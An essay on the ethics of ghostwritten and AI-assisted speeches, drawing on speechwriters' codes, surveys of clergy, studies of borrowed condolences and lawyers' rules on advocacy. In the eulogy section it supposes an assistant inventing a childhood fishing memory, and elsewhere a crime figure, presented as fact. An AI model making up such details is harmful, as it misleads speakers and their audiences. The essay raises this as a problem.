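Under the code of ethics of the Professional Speechwriters Association, a trade body, speechwriters are supposed to serve "listeners as well as the speaker" and to confront a client who asks them to include deceptive, misleading or false material. But the code does not require them to refuse or resign if the client insists, and they are also supposed to keep the client's affairs as confidential as the client wants.

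The plagiarism clause in the Professional Speechwriters Association's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* (2020) said only that speechwriters never plagiarize. The current version adds that they take responsibility for their sourcing, "including AI", and share it as openly as their clients demand and expect. A speechwriter who uses an AI assistant is therefore responsible for what it produces, but the client decides how much anyone else learns about it. The association encourages its members to use AI. Its lead AI instructor, Brent Kerrigan, recommends it for the tedious parts of the job in the white paper *AI Will Lead to a Golden Age of Speechwriting*.

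Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, surveyed twenty speechwriters she reached through two professional conferences. Twelve wrote for governments and five for businesses. One of the others freelanced, one worked for an American presidential foundation, and one wrote for the vice-chancellor of Cambridge University. They answered open and closed questions on paper or online.

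Most of the speechwriters rejected Ernest Bormann's 1961 charge that ghostwriting is deceitful. One called it "ridiculous" and another "stupid". They generally thought that the speaker owns the speech and that their job is to help the speaker express it. But some saw an ethical problem when the speaker and the writer had hardly worked together, or when lobbyists or sponsors had written the text. By that standard, it is also questionable for a speaker to type one line into an AI assistant and read out the first draft.

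Świątczak-Wasilewska also asked speechwriters whether they would write a speech that went against their own convictions. Most of the political speechwriters said they would, and one who wrote for a Dutch prime minister claimed to have done so "a million times". The Professional Speechwriters Association's *Speechwriting, right or wrong* reports that a speechwriter looking for work told the association she would happily write for or against a casino. Lawyers have a similar excuse for arguing a client's case, but that excuse depends on an opponent and a judge testing what they say.

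The American business speechwriters in the survey were more reluctant. They named clients they would not write for, including tobacco companies, anti-abortion groups and the drug company Purdue Pharma. One would quit rather than write a speech meant to harm people. These refusals are hard to explain if only the speaker is responsible for the words, although some writers may have been protecting their reputations.

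The survey is better evidence of the reasons speechwriters give than of how common their views are. The sample is small, the respondents volunteered, and they had an interest in defending their profession. The paper also rarely reports how many respondents held each view.

### What responsibility can mean for an assistant

An assistant can do some of what the code asks of a speechwriter. It can question a figure, warn the speaker that a paragraph is misleading, or decline to write it. But this ability alone doesn't make the assistant blameworthy when it fails to do these things.

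If assistants are moral agents, they could in principle deserve blame as a human aide does, but they are poorly placed to answer afterwards for what they wrote. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), note that guidelines for medical journals require authors to be accountable for all aspects of their work. Language models cannot meet this condition, so *Nature* and *Science* do not accept them as authors. Speeches raise the same problem, because when a listener complains about a false claim, the assistant that drafted it may have no record of the conversation and, as far as we know, loses nothing it cares about when people stop trusting it.

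One can also treat the assistant as a product and ask which person or company should answer for it. The law sometimes makes people answer for harm done by an animal or machine they own or control, even if they did nothing to cause it. Gardner calls this bearing the risk, and employers bear a similar risk for what their employees do. With an AI-written speech, the speaker controls how the text is used, and the developer controls how the assistant tends to write, so each could bear part of the risk.

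How much responsibility the developer should bear depends on how closely it was involved. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to later harms but may be blameless, while the consultants are joint wrongdoers. The developer of a general-purpose assistant is more like the researcher when one of its many users writes a misleading speech with it. A company that built a tool to help a campaign frighten pensioners would be more like the consultants.

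Some philosophers worry that AI systems create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly be held responsible for an output because the user did not choose it and the developer did not foresee it. Others reply that existing moral and legal standards can be used to trace responsibility to the people who design and control the system. Speeches leave less room for a gap than many uses of AI, because a person has chosen to say the words in public.

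Suppose a councillor checks an assistant's accident figures as carefully as anyone could expect, and the developer has taken reasonable care over accuracy, but a false figure gets through. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the councillor still has to correct the record, and the developer should find out what went wrong if it learns of the error. Treating the assistant as a product therefore works reasonably well for speeches, whatever philosophers decide about its moral agency. On this view, the developer has the duty to be candid with speakers, and must build an assistant that warns them as a good speechwriter would.

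### Credit and blame for an AI-assisted speech

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that credit and blame for AI-assisted text follow different rules. People can deserve blame for harm they caused through carelessness, even without effort or intention. To deserve credit for something good, they must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice. A best man who reads out an AI-written toast without checking it is to blame if it insults the bride's mother. If the guests love it, he deserves less credit than if he had written it himself.

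They also recommend that people say how far they relied on a model, partly so that others can judge how much credit is due. They disclosed their own use of ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document for the article. They think that using a model to rephrase a small amount of text requires no disclosure.

Later experiments in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore gave the argument some support. Participants generally gave people more credit for good text produced with a model personalized to them, but personalization mostly didn't affect blame for harmful text. This makes sense if people think a personalized model reflects more of the user's own work. British participants also blamed people more for harmful text if those people had used a model, personalized or not.

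The argument needs a qualification for speeches, because audiences give speakers credit for more than the writing. Paul Keating took a political risk by acknowledging at Redfern that settlers had murdered Indigenous people, and he deserves credit for that even if Don Watson chose every word. Likewise, a speaker who says something unpopular in an assistant's words deserves as much credit for courage as one who wrote the speech alone, though less for eloquence.

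### One ghostwriter for thousands of speakers

Another argument concerns the combined effect of many speeches, each of which may be harmless on its own. About one word in ten spoken in British parliamentary debates comes from text drafted with AI help, according to an analysis by The Economist published in Croatian in Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). If many of those speakers use the same model, any slight bias in its writing will shift all their speeches in the same direction.

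Suppose 10,000 people use the same assistant to write speeches about local hospitals, and each speaks to 100 listeners. The model tends to emphasize costs, which moves every audience 0.2 points toward closing hospitals, whichever side the speaker is on. If opinion is evenly spread, as in the earlier example of the public meeting, this changes one listener's mind for every five speeches, on average, so most speeches change nobody's mind. But across all 10,000 speeches, 2,000 people change their minds, all in favor of closing hospitals.

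Now suppose that 10,000 human ghostwriters write the speeches instead. Each has a lean of the same strength, but it is equally likely to go in either direction, so most of the effects cancel. The typical net effect grows only with the square root of the number of writers. Here it is 0.2 × √10,000, or 20 listeners, and it would rarely exceed 40. Real speechwriters are less independent, since they follow party lines and copy each other's phrases, so the true difference between the two cases would be smaller.

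The main reply is that speakers edit their drafts and choose what to say. Downing Street said that Andy Burnham's team did not use ChatGPT's suggestions for his Cardiff speech, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). But editing would have to be very thorough to solve the problem. If 23 percent of the speakers edited their drafts, the rate Röttger and colleagues found, and all of them removed the lean completely, the speeches would still change 1,540 listeners. To reduce that number to 40, speakers would have to remove 98 percent of the lean. They are unlikely to notice it, because an emphasis on costs looks normal in a single speech.

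Choosing between assistants could do more to offset a model's lean. If half the speakers used a rival model with an equal and opposite lean, the two effects would cancel. This works only if the models lean in different directions, and a speaker who wants a good draft soon has little reason to check whether they do.

Under both Kutz's view and Lawson's, the speakers are not complicit in the overall effect, because they don't intend it or know about it. The developer can test for a lean by comparing thousands of drafts, and can retrain the model if it finds one. Not every lean is wrong, since any way of writing emphasizes some things over others. But the developer would have to answer for a harmful lean even under the two ideas that Kutz rejects, because the developer makes a difference to the outcome and has control over it.

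## Sermons and eulogies: when the audience expects the speaker's own conviction

Most people assume that politicians have speechwriters, and few mind, but they expect more from someone who preaches or mourns. A minister who tells a congregation to forgive its enemies is vouching for a moral teaching, and people expect her to believe it and to have thought about what following it would require of them. A son who speaks at his father's funeral is vouching for what he remembers and how he feels. A ghostwriter can supply good sentences for either speaker, but not the belief or the memory behind them. Much of the debate about AI in churches and at funerals concerns whether speakers can bring their own beliefs and memories to a text they did not write.

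### Augustine on borrowed sermons

Preachers were using other people's sermons long before the Book of Homilies. Augustine of Hippo, a bishop in Roman North Africa, defended them in the last book of *On Christian Doctrine*, which he finished in about 426. The chapter *It is Permissible for a Preacher to Deliver to the People*, available in English from the online library CCEL, concerns men who speak well but cannot compose a sermon. Augustine says nobody can blame them for memorizing and preaching what a wiser man has written, "supposing them to do it without deception". He also thought the practice had an advantage, because preachers who share one good teacher's text will not contradict each other.

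Augustine then considers whether a preacher who borrows a sermon is doing what the prophet Jeremiah condemned, stealing God's words from another person. He replies that God's word belongs to everyone who obeys it, and that the real thief is the man who speaks well and lives badly, since his fine words have nothing to do with his conduct. Even if a wicked man writes a true sermon for a good man to preach, the good man receives from someone else "what really belongs to himself".

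Augustine doesn't explain what would count as deception. He may have meant pretending to have composed the sermon. But most of the chapter is about hypocrisy, so he seems to have cared more that the preacher lived by the words than that the congregation knew who wrote them. A minister could find some support in the chapter for keeping quiet about using AI, but not for accepting compliments on the writing.

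His argument applies fairly easily to AI assistants because he did not require the writer to have faith or a good character. The advantage he saw in a shared text applies less well. He was thinking of one reliable teacher, but two ministers who ask an assistant for a sermon on baptism may get different theology, and neither sermon may match what their church teaches.

### The case for the preacher's own work

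Critics of AI sermons think that preparing a sermon is part of what a preacher gives the congregation. In his February 19 *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) asked priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (a homily is a sermon on the day's Scripture readings). He compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use. He also said that giving a true homily means sharing the faith, which AI will never be able to do, and that people want to see their priest's own faith and experience of Christ.

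He made these remarks while answering a question about how to reach people in a secular city. Much of his answer was about getting to know a community. He said he finds a different Rome each time he moves back, and that a priest who changes parishes cannot assume what worked in the last one will work in the next.

The comparison with a muscle applies as much to a homily copied from a book as to one from ChatGPT. It would hold even if every homily turned out well, because the harm is to the priest's abilities over many years. The point about faith is a weaker objection to AI drafts. A machine cannot share a faith it lacks, but the priest who delivers its draft may have strong faith, and Leo XIV told the priests that they offer "something that is not ours". Knowing the parish is the hardest requirement for an assistant to meet, since it usually has only what the priest types. A priest who can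 describe the parish well enough to get a fitting homily has already done much of the work of preparing one.

Justin Lester, a pastor in California, has tried to supply some of that knowledge with software. Bhutani (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal* that Lester built PastorGPT, a chatbot that learns only from a given pastor's sermons and teaching, and that more than thirty churches run versions of it. Congregants confide in the chatbot, which passes recurring themes to the pastor without names. In 2025 it detected a surge in teenagers talking about bullying, and Lester based a lesson on the subject. The lesson responded to a real need in his church, although he learned of that need through the chatbot rather than from the teenagers directly.

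Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, objects to using AI to draft anything spoken in worship. She told Bhutani that churches may be among the last institutions where people encounter another human being directly. But preachers have always relied on commentaries and other people's sermons, so she needs to explain why a chatbot comes between preacher and congregation more than a book does. It may do so because, unlike a book, it can respond to the week's news. In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, Dwight Lee Wolter, a Congregational minister on Long Island, asked ChatGPT what he should tell his congregation the next morning. He thought the prayer it wrote was nearly perfect, but his congregation may still have wanted to know what he himself thought about the shooting.

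The best argument for using an AI assistant is that it gives a pastor time for other duties. Darrell Stetler II leads a small church in Oklahoma City for $600 a week plus a housing stipend, and takes construction jobs on the side. He used to spend 10 to 15 hours on a sermon. Chatbots save him several of those hours, which he says he spends on people, including members in the hospital. He checks what the chatbots produce, but he once hurriedly put an AI-generated image on a slide without noticing a topless woman in the background, and a member of the congregation had to tell him.

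### What clergy do

In one of the first public trials of an AI-written sermon, around New Year 2023, Rabbi Joshua Franklin of the Jewish Center of the Hamptons, in New York State, told his congregation that he was about to deliver a plagiarized sermon and asked them to guess who had written it. They guessed, among others, his father and Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi. When Franklin said it was ChatGPT, some people clapped, and he told them he was "deathly afraid". The sermon had evidently passed for the work of a good rabbi, but his listeners knew from the start that Franklin hadn't written it, so the trial didn't show how people would feel if they found out afterwards.

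Many clergy now use AI, although estimates of how many vary widely. In a 2024 online survey of senior Protestant clergy by the research firm Barna, 12 percent were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43 percent saw its merits for preparation and research, according to Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). Barna's *New Research* reports that 24 percent of pastors were writing or editing sermons with AI by December 2025. Barna points out that the earlier question was about comfort and the later one about practice, although Bhutani presents the 24 percent as a rise from 12 percent. A pastor can use AI and be uncomfortable about it, and 40 percent of those in the later survey said they felt conflicted.

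The highest figures come from an annual survey by organizations that help churches use technology. Exponential's *AI in Churches 2025* (2025) reports that 64 percent of pastors use AI for sermon preparation. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) gives the same figure for the following year, up from 43 percent in 2024. People who answer a survey from such organizations are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most clergy. A large sample would not correct for this, even if, as ChurchTechToday's *2025 State Of AI In The Church National Survey Results Are In* (2025) says, its 594 responses were enough for 95 percent confidence.

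Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the strongest design. The researchers drew a random sample from a list of all Protestant churches and interviewed 1,003 senior pastors by phone. Ten percent regularly used AI for ministry, and 32 percent were experimenting with it.

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Barna, early 2024 | Senior Protestant clergy, online | 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons |
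| Exponential and partners, 2025 | 594 church leaders | 64% of pastors used AI for sermon preparation |
| Lifeway Research, September 2025 | 1,003 Protestant pastors, by phone | 42% used AI for ministry |
| Barna, December 2025 | 442 Protestant pastors, online | 24% wrote or edited sermons with AI |
| ChurchTechToday and partners, 2026 | 509 church leaders | 64% of those who preach had used AI in sermon preparation |

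The two surveys produced very different estimates of how many pastors use AI. Only 13 percent of the pastors in Barna's December survey said they did not use it, compared with 56 percent of those Lifeway Research had called three months earlier. The questions may explain part of the gap, because Barna counted uses such as graphic design and office work, which some pastors may not think of as ministry. Barna's online survey may also have reached more pastors who are comfortable with technology. Neither result suggests that most pastors have AI write their sermons.

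Lifeway Research also asked pastors what concerned them about using AI in ministry. The most common concern, which 84 percent chose, was that they would have to assume its output contained errors and edit it. Sixty-two percent were concerned about people not disclosing their use of AI, and 59 percent about plagiarism. Fifty-five percent agreed that God has always shared his Word through people and that AI isn't a person. Baptists were more likely than Methodists to choose this last concern (66 percent to 47 percent).

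In the 2026 survey, only 9 percent of churches had a formal AI policy, and 46 percent had not told their congregations about their use of AI in any form. Some denominations have given general guidance. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution encouraging people to use AI tools honestly and transparently, a standard close to Augustine's condition for borrowed sermons.

### Whether a preacher can borrow moral understanding

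Philosophers have a related debate about moral testimony, which means telling someone what is right or wrong. Hills (2013) begins *Moral Testimony* with a puzzle. Someone may believe a knowledgeable friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd for him simply to take the friend's word on whether it is wrong to eat them, even if the friend is right.

Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. It consists of six abilities that people generally have to learn through practice, like swimming. Understanding helps people judge new cases and act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on this account his action has no moral worth.

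Suppose a minister asks an assistant for a sermon on forgiveness. The assistant writes one arguing that people should forgive those who wrong them even without an apology, because forgiving means giving up hatred, which a person can do alone. After the service, a woman asks the minister whether this means she has to go back to her violent husband.

| Ability, according to Hills | What it requires of the minister |
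|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the draft's argument |
| Explain the point in one's own words | Explain it to a child without the draft |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Work out from what forgiveness is that it needs no apology |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | See that the woman can forgive her husband and still stay away from him |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Say why no apology is needed when someone challenges the claim |
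| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | Explain to the woman why she need not go back |

A minister can follow the draft just by reading it carefully. The woman's question is harder because the draft didn't cover her situation, and a minister who had merely read it aloud might give her a dangerous answer. A minister who has studied the draft, accepts it and can defend it should see that giving up hatred does not mean moving back in. The minister then has the understanding that Hills describes, which she could not simply take from someone else but could gain by working on a text she didn't write.

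*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, a reply to Hills, supports this conclusion. It distinguishes deferring to what someone says from cooperative testimony, which it argues can be a source of moral understanding. A minister who questions an assistant's reasons and raises objections is doing more than deferring. The danger is that a busy minister will skip this step and approve a draft in a few minutes, without having to find reasons for its claims as they would when writing the sermon themselves.

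Some philosophers think relying on moral testimony is often fine. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. She thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Paulina Sliwa argues that relying on moral testimony seems odd partly because the usual examples are disputed questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, and it is hard to find anyone reliable on those. Julia Markovits compares moral testimony to a doctor's advice, which gives a patient good reason to take a medicine even if the patient doesn't know how it works.

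These arguments work better as a defense of people who have to act than of people who have to teach. Peter may be right to trust the women, but he would be a poor choice to preach about sexism. In Markovits's comparison, the preacher is supposed to be the doctor and the congregation her patients, so if she passes on an assistant's advice that she doesn't understand, she is handing out someone else's prescriptions. On disputed questions, Sliwa's argument also gives the preacher no reason to trust the assistant.

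Many churches expect preachers to defer to Scripture and the church's teaching. An assistant can help with that only if it reports the teaching accurately. In the 2026 survey, 75 percent of the church leaders named theological misalignment as a top ethical concern.

Robert Howell objects to moral testimony because of its effect on character. Someone who learns from others that giving to the needy is right may know it and still feel no wish to give. This is close to Augustine's complaint about the man who speaks well and lives badly. Hills answers that trusting a reliable person can be a first step toward virtue, with the right feelings and motives coming later. A preacher could likewise begin by delivering a sermon on generosity that an assistant wrote, and then start giving.

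### Experiments with robot preachers

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested whether automated preaching weakens people's attachment to their religion. They relied on a theory that religious leaders earn credibility by making sacrifices, such as celibacy, that they would be unlikely to keep up without real belief. A robot has no beliefs and makes no sacrifices, so they expected it to be less credible.

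Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot named Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen and invited them to donate any of it to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of Mindar's listeners donated, compared with 80 percent of the human preacher's. The two groups had heard different sermons. Mindar's listeners were also less likely to believe in God, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations.

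At a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot and a human delivered the same sermon on different days. Visitors who heard the robot donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. They also rated the preacher and the temple as less credible. This was a better test, although the researchers randomized days rather than individual visitors. The data covered only two weeks and 239 people, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

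The third study was the only one about who wrote a sermon. The researchers had 274 American participants, recruited as Christians, read the same text online, and told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Participants imagined hearing it at their place of worship. Those told that AI had written it expected to feel less religious commitment, scoring 5.4 out of 10 compared with 6.4. Because Jackson had written the sermon himself, before ChatGPT came out, the study measured how people react to the idea of an AI sermon, not how good such sermons are.

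None of these studies had a human preacher deliver a text written by AI. The researchers' theory suggests that such a preacher would lose less credibility than a robot, since a pastor like Stetler still makes sacrifices for his faith whoever drafts his sermons. But congregants may count the hours of preparation among those sacrifices and think less of a pastor who gives them up. The Singapore results also suggest that congregants who found out might think less of the church too.

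### A funeral speech credited to Aspasia

Plato's dialogue *Menexenus* is about a ghostwritten funeral speech. Athens is about to choose someone to speak at the public funeral of its war dead. Socrates says the job is easy, because speakers have their speeches ready in advance and it isn't hard to praise Athenians to Athenians. He jokes that such speeches make him feel taller and nobler for days. Then he recites one he says he learned from Aspasia, the partner of the statesman Pericles. He says she improvised part of it and put the rest together from scraps left over from the funeral speech she had written for Pericles.

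Scholars disagree about how seriously Plato meant all this. The speech mentions events from more than a decade after Socrates died, and it gives a very flattering account of Athens's wars. Near the end, it includes a message from the dead to their sons and parents. Menexenus seems to doubt that Aspasia wrote the speech, but he thanks whoever did, and thanks Socrates even more for reciting it.

Aspasia could reuse old material because the speech was on behalf of the city, and any respected citizen could have delivered it. A family eulogy offers less room for reuse because the memories in it have to come from someone who has them, though the general praise can come from anywhere.

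### The invented memory

Suppose a man has to speak at his father's funeral. He gives an assistant these notes: his father was a postman for 26 years, made terrible puns, worked most weekends when the children were small, and never missed one of his granddaughter's soccer games. He asks for a three-minute eulogy that includes a childhood memory. The draft contains this passage:

> When I was seven, Dad took me fishing at the reservoir. We caught one fish all day, and I dropped it back in the water. Dad watched it swim away and said, "Well, he's off the hook."

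The man asked for a childhood memory but didn't provide one, so the assistant made up a fishing trip. The story included a pun, which makes it more believable to anyone who knew his father.

The son knows he never went on the fishing trip that the assistant invented for his father's eulogy, but he is tempted to use it. He is tired, the funeral is tomorrow, and the story is better than anything he can remember. If he tells it, he is lying to people who have almost no way to check, and few of them would question a bereaved son. His daughter may still be telling the story years later. Other speakers may not know that what they are reading is false. A candidate may believe a crime figure that an assistant invented, and a hired celebrant who had never met the father could believe the fishing story, because it would look like something the family had mentioned.

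Leaving things out is different from making them up. The son could praise his father for going to all of his granddaughter's games and say nothing about the weekends he worked. People expect kindness at a funeral and know that a eulogy isn't a full biography. Few would feel cheated if they later learned about the weekends, but many would if they learned that the fishing trip never happened.

Generosity has limits, however. "He was always there for us" would be false, however kindly the son meant it. If the father had been cruel to someone in the front row, a speech about his gentleness could wrong that person, even if every story in it was true. In this case, the son can be both honest and generous with the material in his notes:

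> Dad worked most weekends when we were small. Then he got a granddaughter, and he never missed a game.

These two sentences imply that the father was making up for lost time. The son has to decide whether he believes that, because the assistant can't know.

In *The rise of the robot eulogisers*, Muir defends AI eulogies by arguing that the software only arranges fragments of memory into a coherent story, as anyone does when celebrating a life. That defense applies to the second passage but not the first, which contains no memory to arrange. An assistant could avoid the problem by asking the son for a memory or leaving a marked gap. In *Origin Stories and Final Words*, digitalwidow offers mourners a prompt that tells the assistant not to make up facts and to ask when it is unsure. Few people writing their first eulogy would think to add these instructions.

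The draft may also contain feelings the son never mentioned, such as "I think of him whenever it rains". Unlike the line about the fishing trip, a general line about grief might turn out to be true when he reads it. People often recognize their own feelings in a hymn or a poem, and he can sincerely say a sentence he did not write. He should cut the line about rain if it isn't true of him.

### How people judge borrowed condolences

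People have long accepted printed words of sympathy. *Consoling the Bereaved* describes an analysis of 100 sympathy cards from two American companies, in which the most common messages were expressions of care. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) argues that a card is widely understood to mean that the sender cares and is thinking of you, while AI-generated condolences do not have a stable meaning yet. They might acquire one if people sent them openly, but recipients have no chance to get used to them when senders hide their use of AI.

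Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, compared AI with an older kind of ghostwriter, the florist. They showed 120 people a note that Roberta had sent with flowers to a friend in the hospital, who had either just given birth or was terminally ill. Participants rated the note on a five-point scale. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, used ChatGPT, or asked the florist to write it, and rated it again.

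| Who wrote the note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| The florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

The note lost about as much authenticity when the florist had written it as when ChatGPT had. Dorigoni and Giardino emphasize that ChatGPT led to the steepest declines, but the differences between ChatGPT and the florist were not statistically significant. Participants seem to have objected mainly because Roberta hadn't written the note herself. With only 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The note was also a general message of support with no memories in it, and nobody in the study was ill or grieving.

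The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, by Scott Claessens and colleagues, reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for a range of tasks. Participants were harshest about personal writing such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and saw those who used AI for it as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This remained true when the users finished the text themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. A eulogy is also personal writing, so a mourner who tells people that AI helped write it may be judged harshly as a result.

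It isn't clear how far a mourner can avoid this by using AI only for polishing. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at Michigan State University, and a line at the bottom acknowledged the use of ChatGPT. The university apologized after an outcry. Tutorial notes from the University of Edinburgh suggest that people might have reacted differently if staff had written the message and used AI only to improve the style. But some readers object even to a small contribution. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a reader who learned that AI had contributed 30 percent of a letter of encouragement said they had wanted only a few words in the writer's "own voice". One reader's comment doesn't show how common this reaction is.

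Studies of written messages also leave out what a mourner adds by speaking. Pursuit, arguing against AI eulogies, cites research in which people's brains showed less of one kind of activity in response to a synthesized voice than to a natural one. But a mourner who reads an AI draft aloud uses a natural voice, which may break in places the assistant could not have planned.

Families are using AI to write tributes, regardless of how participants in experiments judge the practice. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* report that funeral directors increasingly ask relatives whether they would like AI to write the obituary. Passare, which makes software for funeral homes, said its AI tool had written tens of thousands of them. An obituary is easier to delegate than a eulogy because it is mostly names and dates, and nobody has to deliver it aloud as their own memories.

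*ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes Tori McCun, whose father died suddenly in June 2023. She felt too overwhelmed by grief and stress to write his eulogy, so she turned to ChatGPT, although her three sisters had misgivings. Because the sisters knew beforehand, they could have read the draft before the funeral, and they were better placed than almost anyone to notice a made-up story.

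## Legal advocacy: when the audience expects one-sided argument

A defense lawyer's job is to make the best case for her client that the evidence allows, and the judge and jury know it. The jury doesn't expect her to believe that he is innocent, whereas a congregation expects its minister to believe the sermon.

American professional rules forbid a trial lawyer to tell the jury what she personally thinks. Rule 3.4(e) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with their own changes, bars her from giving a personal opinion on "the justness of a cause", a witness's credibility or the guilt of the accused. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4* has the same wording. She may say "the evidence shows that he was at home" but not "I believe him", because her opinion isn't evidence and jurors might suppose that she knows something they haven't heard. If lawyers could vouch for their clients,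 a lawyer who kept quiet would also seem to admit that her client was guilty.

A closing argument is therefore a performative assertion, and the jury knows this, unlike the audience of most ghostwritten speeches. The D.C. Bar explains in a comment on its rules that an advocate "does not vouch for the evidence" and that the court decides what the evidence is worth.

Lawyers also make sincere assertions in court. When a lawyer tells the judge that she sent a document to the other side on Monday, she is speaking from her own knowledge. The comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3* allow such a statement only if she knows it is true or believes it after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

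### The adversarial excuse

Arguing for a conclusion one doubts would be dishonest in most conversations. Lawyers usually defend it with an argument that philosophers call the adversarial excuse:

1. An opponent replies, and can point out whatever the first lawyer left out.
2. A judge or jury with no stake in the outcome hears both sides before deciding.
3. Rules of evidence exclude unreliable material, and duties of candor forbid both sides to lie.
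4. Under these conditions, two one-sided presentations bring out the truth better than one balanced presentation.
5. So a lawyer who argues one side serves the truth, even when her side is wrong.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim that is hard to test because nobody can rerun trials whose right answer is already known. David Luban argued in "The Adversary System Excuse" (1983) that there is no good evidence for it. Lawyers also work to keep true facts out of court and to make honest witnesses look unreliable. Luban thought the adversary system was worth keeping mainly because it isn't clearly worse than the alternatives and replacing it would be disruptive. He argued that such a weak justification cannot excuse a lawyer who seriously harms someone on a client's behalf. He made an exception for criminal defense, where the lawyer protects one person against the state.

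Charles Fried's defense of lawyers, "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), does not depend on the fourth premise. Fried compared a lawyer to a friend for a limited purpose, to argue that a lawyer may favor a client over strangers with greater needs, just as people may favor their friends. The client needs someone's help to use the rights that the law gives everyone. Critics replied that people don't usually hire their friends. The comparison fits an AI assistant even less well, because the assistant may be helping both sides of the same dispute, which conflict-of-interest rules would stop a lawyer from doing.

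In "Lawyers as Professionals" (1975), Richard Wasserstrom worried about how the lawyer's role affects lawyers themselves, since it lets them ignore considerations that would matter to anyone else. He thought this was easier to justify for a lawyer defending an accused person than for lawyers in general, and he suspected that the habit would spread to the rest of their lives.

Arthur Applbaum raised another objection to the excuse in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). Lawyers sometimes say that what they do isn't deception because the rules of their profession call it advocacy. Applbaum replied that giving an act a new name doesn't make the old one false. If a lawyer persuades a jury that a truthful witness is lying, she has still tried to give the jurors a false belief.

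The ban on vouching partly answers Applbaum, because it keeps the jury from being misled about what the lawyer believes. But it doesn't protect the jury from a false picture of the facts. The jury depends on the opposing side, the judge and the rules for that.

### Where nobody replies

| Condition | Trial | Campaign rally | Sermon |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent replies | Yes, if the other side has a competent lawyer | Elsewhere and later, if at all | No |
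| A neutral listener decides | Yes | No, the audience is mostly supporters | No, the congregation usually trusts the preacher |
| Someone enforces rules on evidence and candor | Yes, the judge | Hardly | Hardly |
| The audience knows that the speaker may not believe the argument | Yes | To some extent | No |

The law does not let lawyers be one-sided when nobody can reply. For instance, a lawyer might ask a judge for an emergency order freezing a bank account before the account's owner hears about it. In such a hearing, the rule published by North Dakota Courts requires the lawyer to tell the judge every fact she knows that would help the judge make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

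A rally is much closer to that hearing than to a trial. The election as a whole is adversarial, since the other candidate has months to reply, but that only helps voters who listen to both candidates. Nobody expects a minister to present the case for atheism, and most sermons don't ask the congregation to settle a disputed question of fact. When one does, for example by urging members to approve a loan for a new roof, the minister is in the same position as the lawyer at the emergency hearing and should tell them the interest rate.

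The first premise is often false in court too. A tenant without a lawyer may face a landlord who has one, and then no competent opponent answers the landlord's case. An assistant that helps the tenant find and state her defense brings the trial closer to the one the excuse assumes, in which both sides are argued competently.

### A closing argument in three requests

Suppose a cyclist is suing a delivery driver, Martin Cole, who hit her while turning a corner at dusk. A bus driver testified that Cole had signaled. The van's recorder, also in evidence, shows he was driving 38 miles an hour where the limit was 30. Cole's lawyer gives an assistant the trial transcript and asks for a paragraph that emphasizes the signal.

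> Ruth Adeyemi was driving the bus behind him. She doesn't know Mr. Cole, and she has nothing to gain here. She told you that his signal was on before he began to turn.

A court expects an advocate to argue one side. The most likely mistake is a line such as "I believe Ruth Adeyemi", which sounds natural in a speech but breaks the rule against vouching for a witness. The advocate can legitimately make the same point by saying "You have no reason to doubt her".

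The lawyer's second request is to leave out the speed. She may do so, because the jury has seen the reading and the cyclist's lawyer will surely bring it up, but a good ghostwriter would warn her that the jurors may wonder why she avoided it. She also has to be careful with what she does say. Under the Kansas comments, failing to disclose something can sometimes amount to misrepresentation, and "nothing in this trial suggests that he was careless" would be plainly false.

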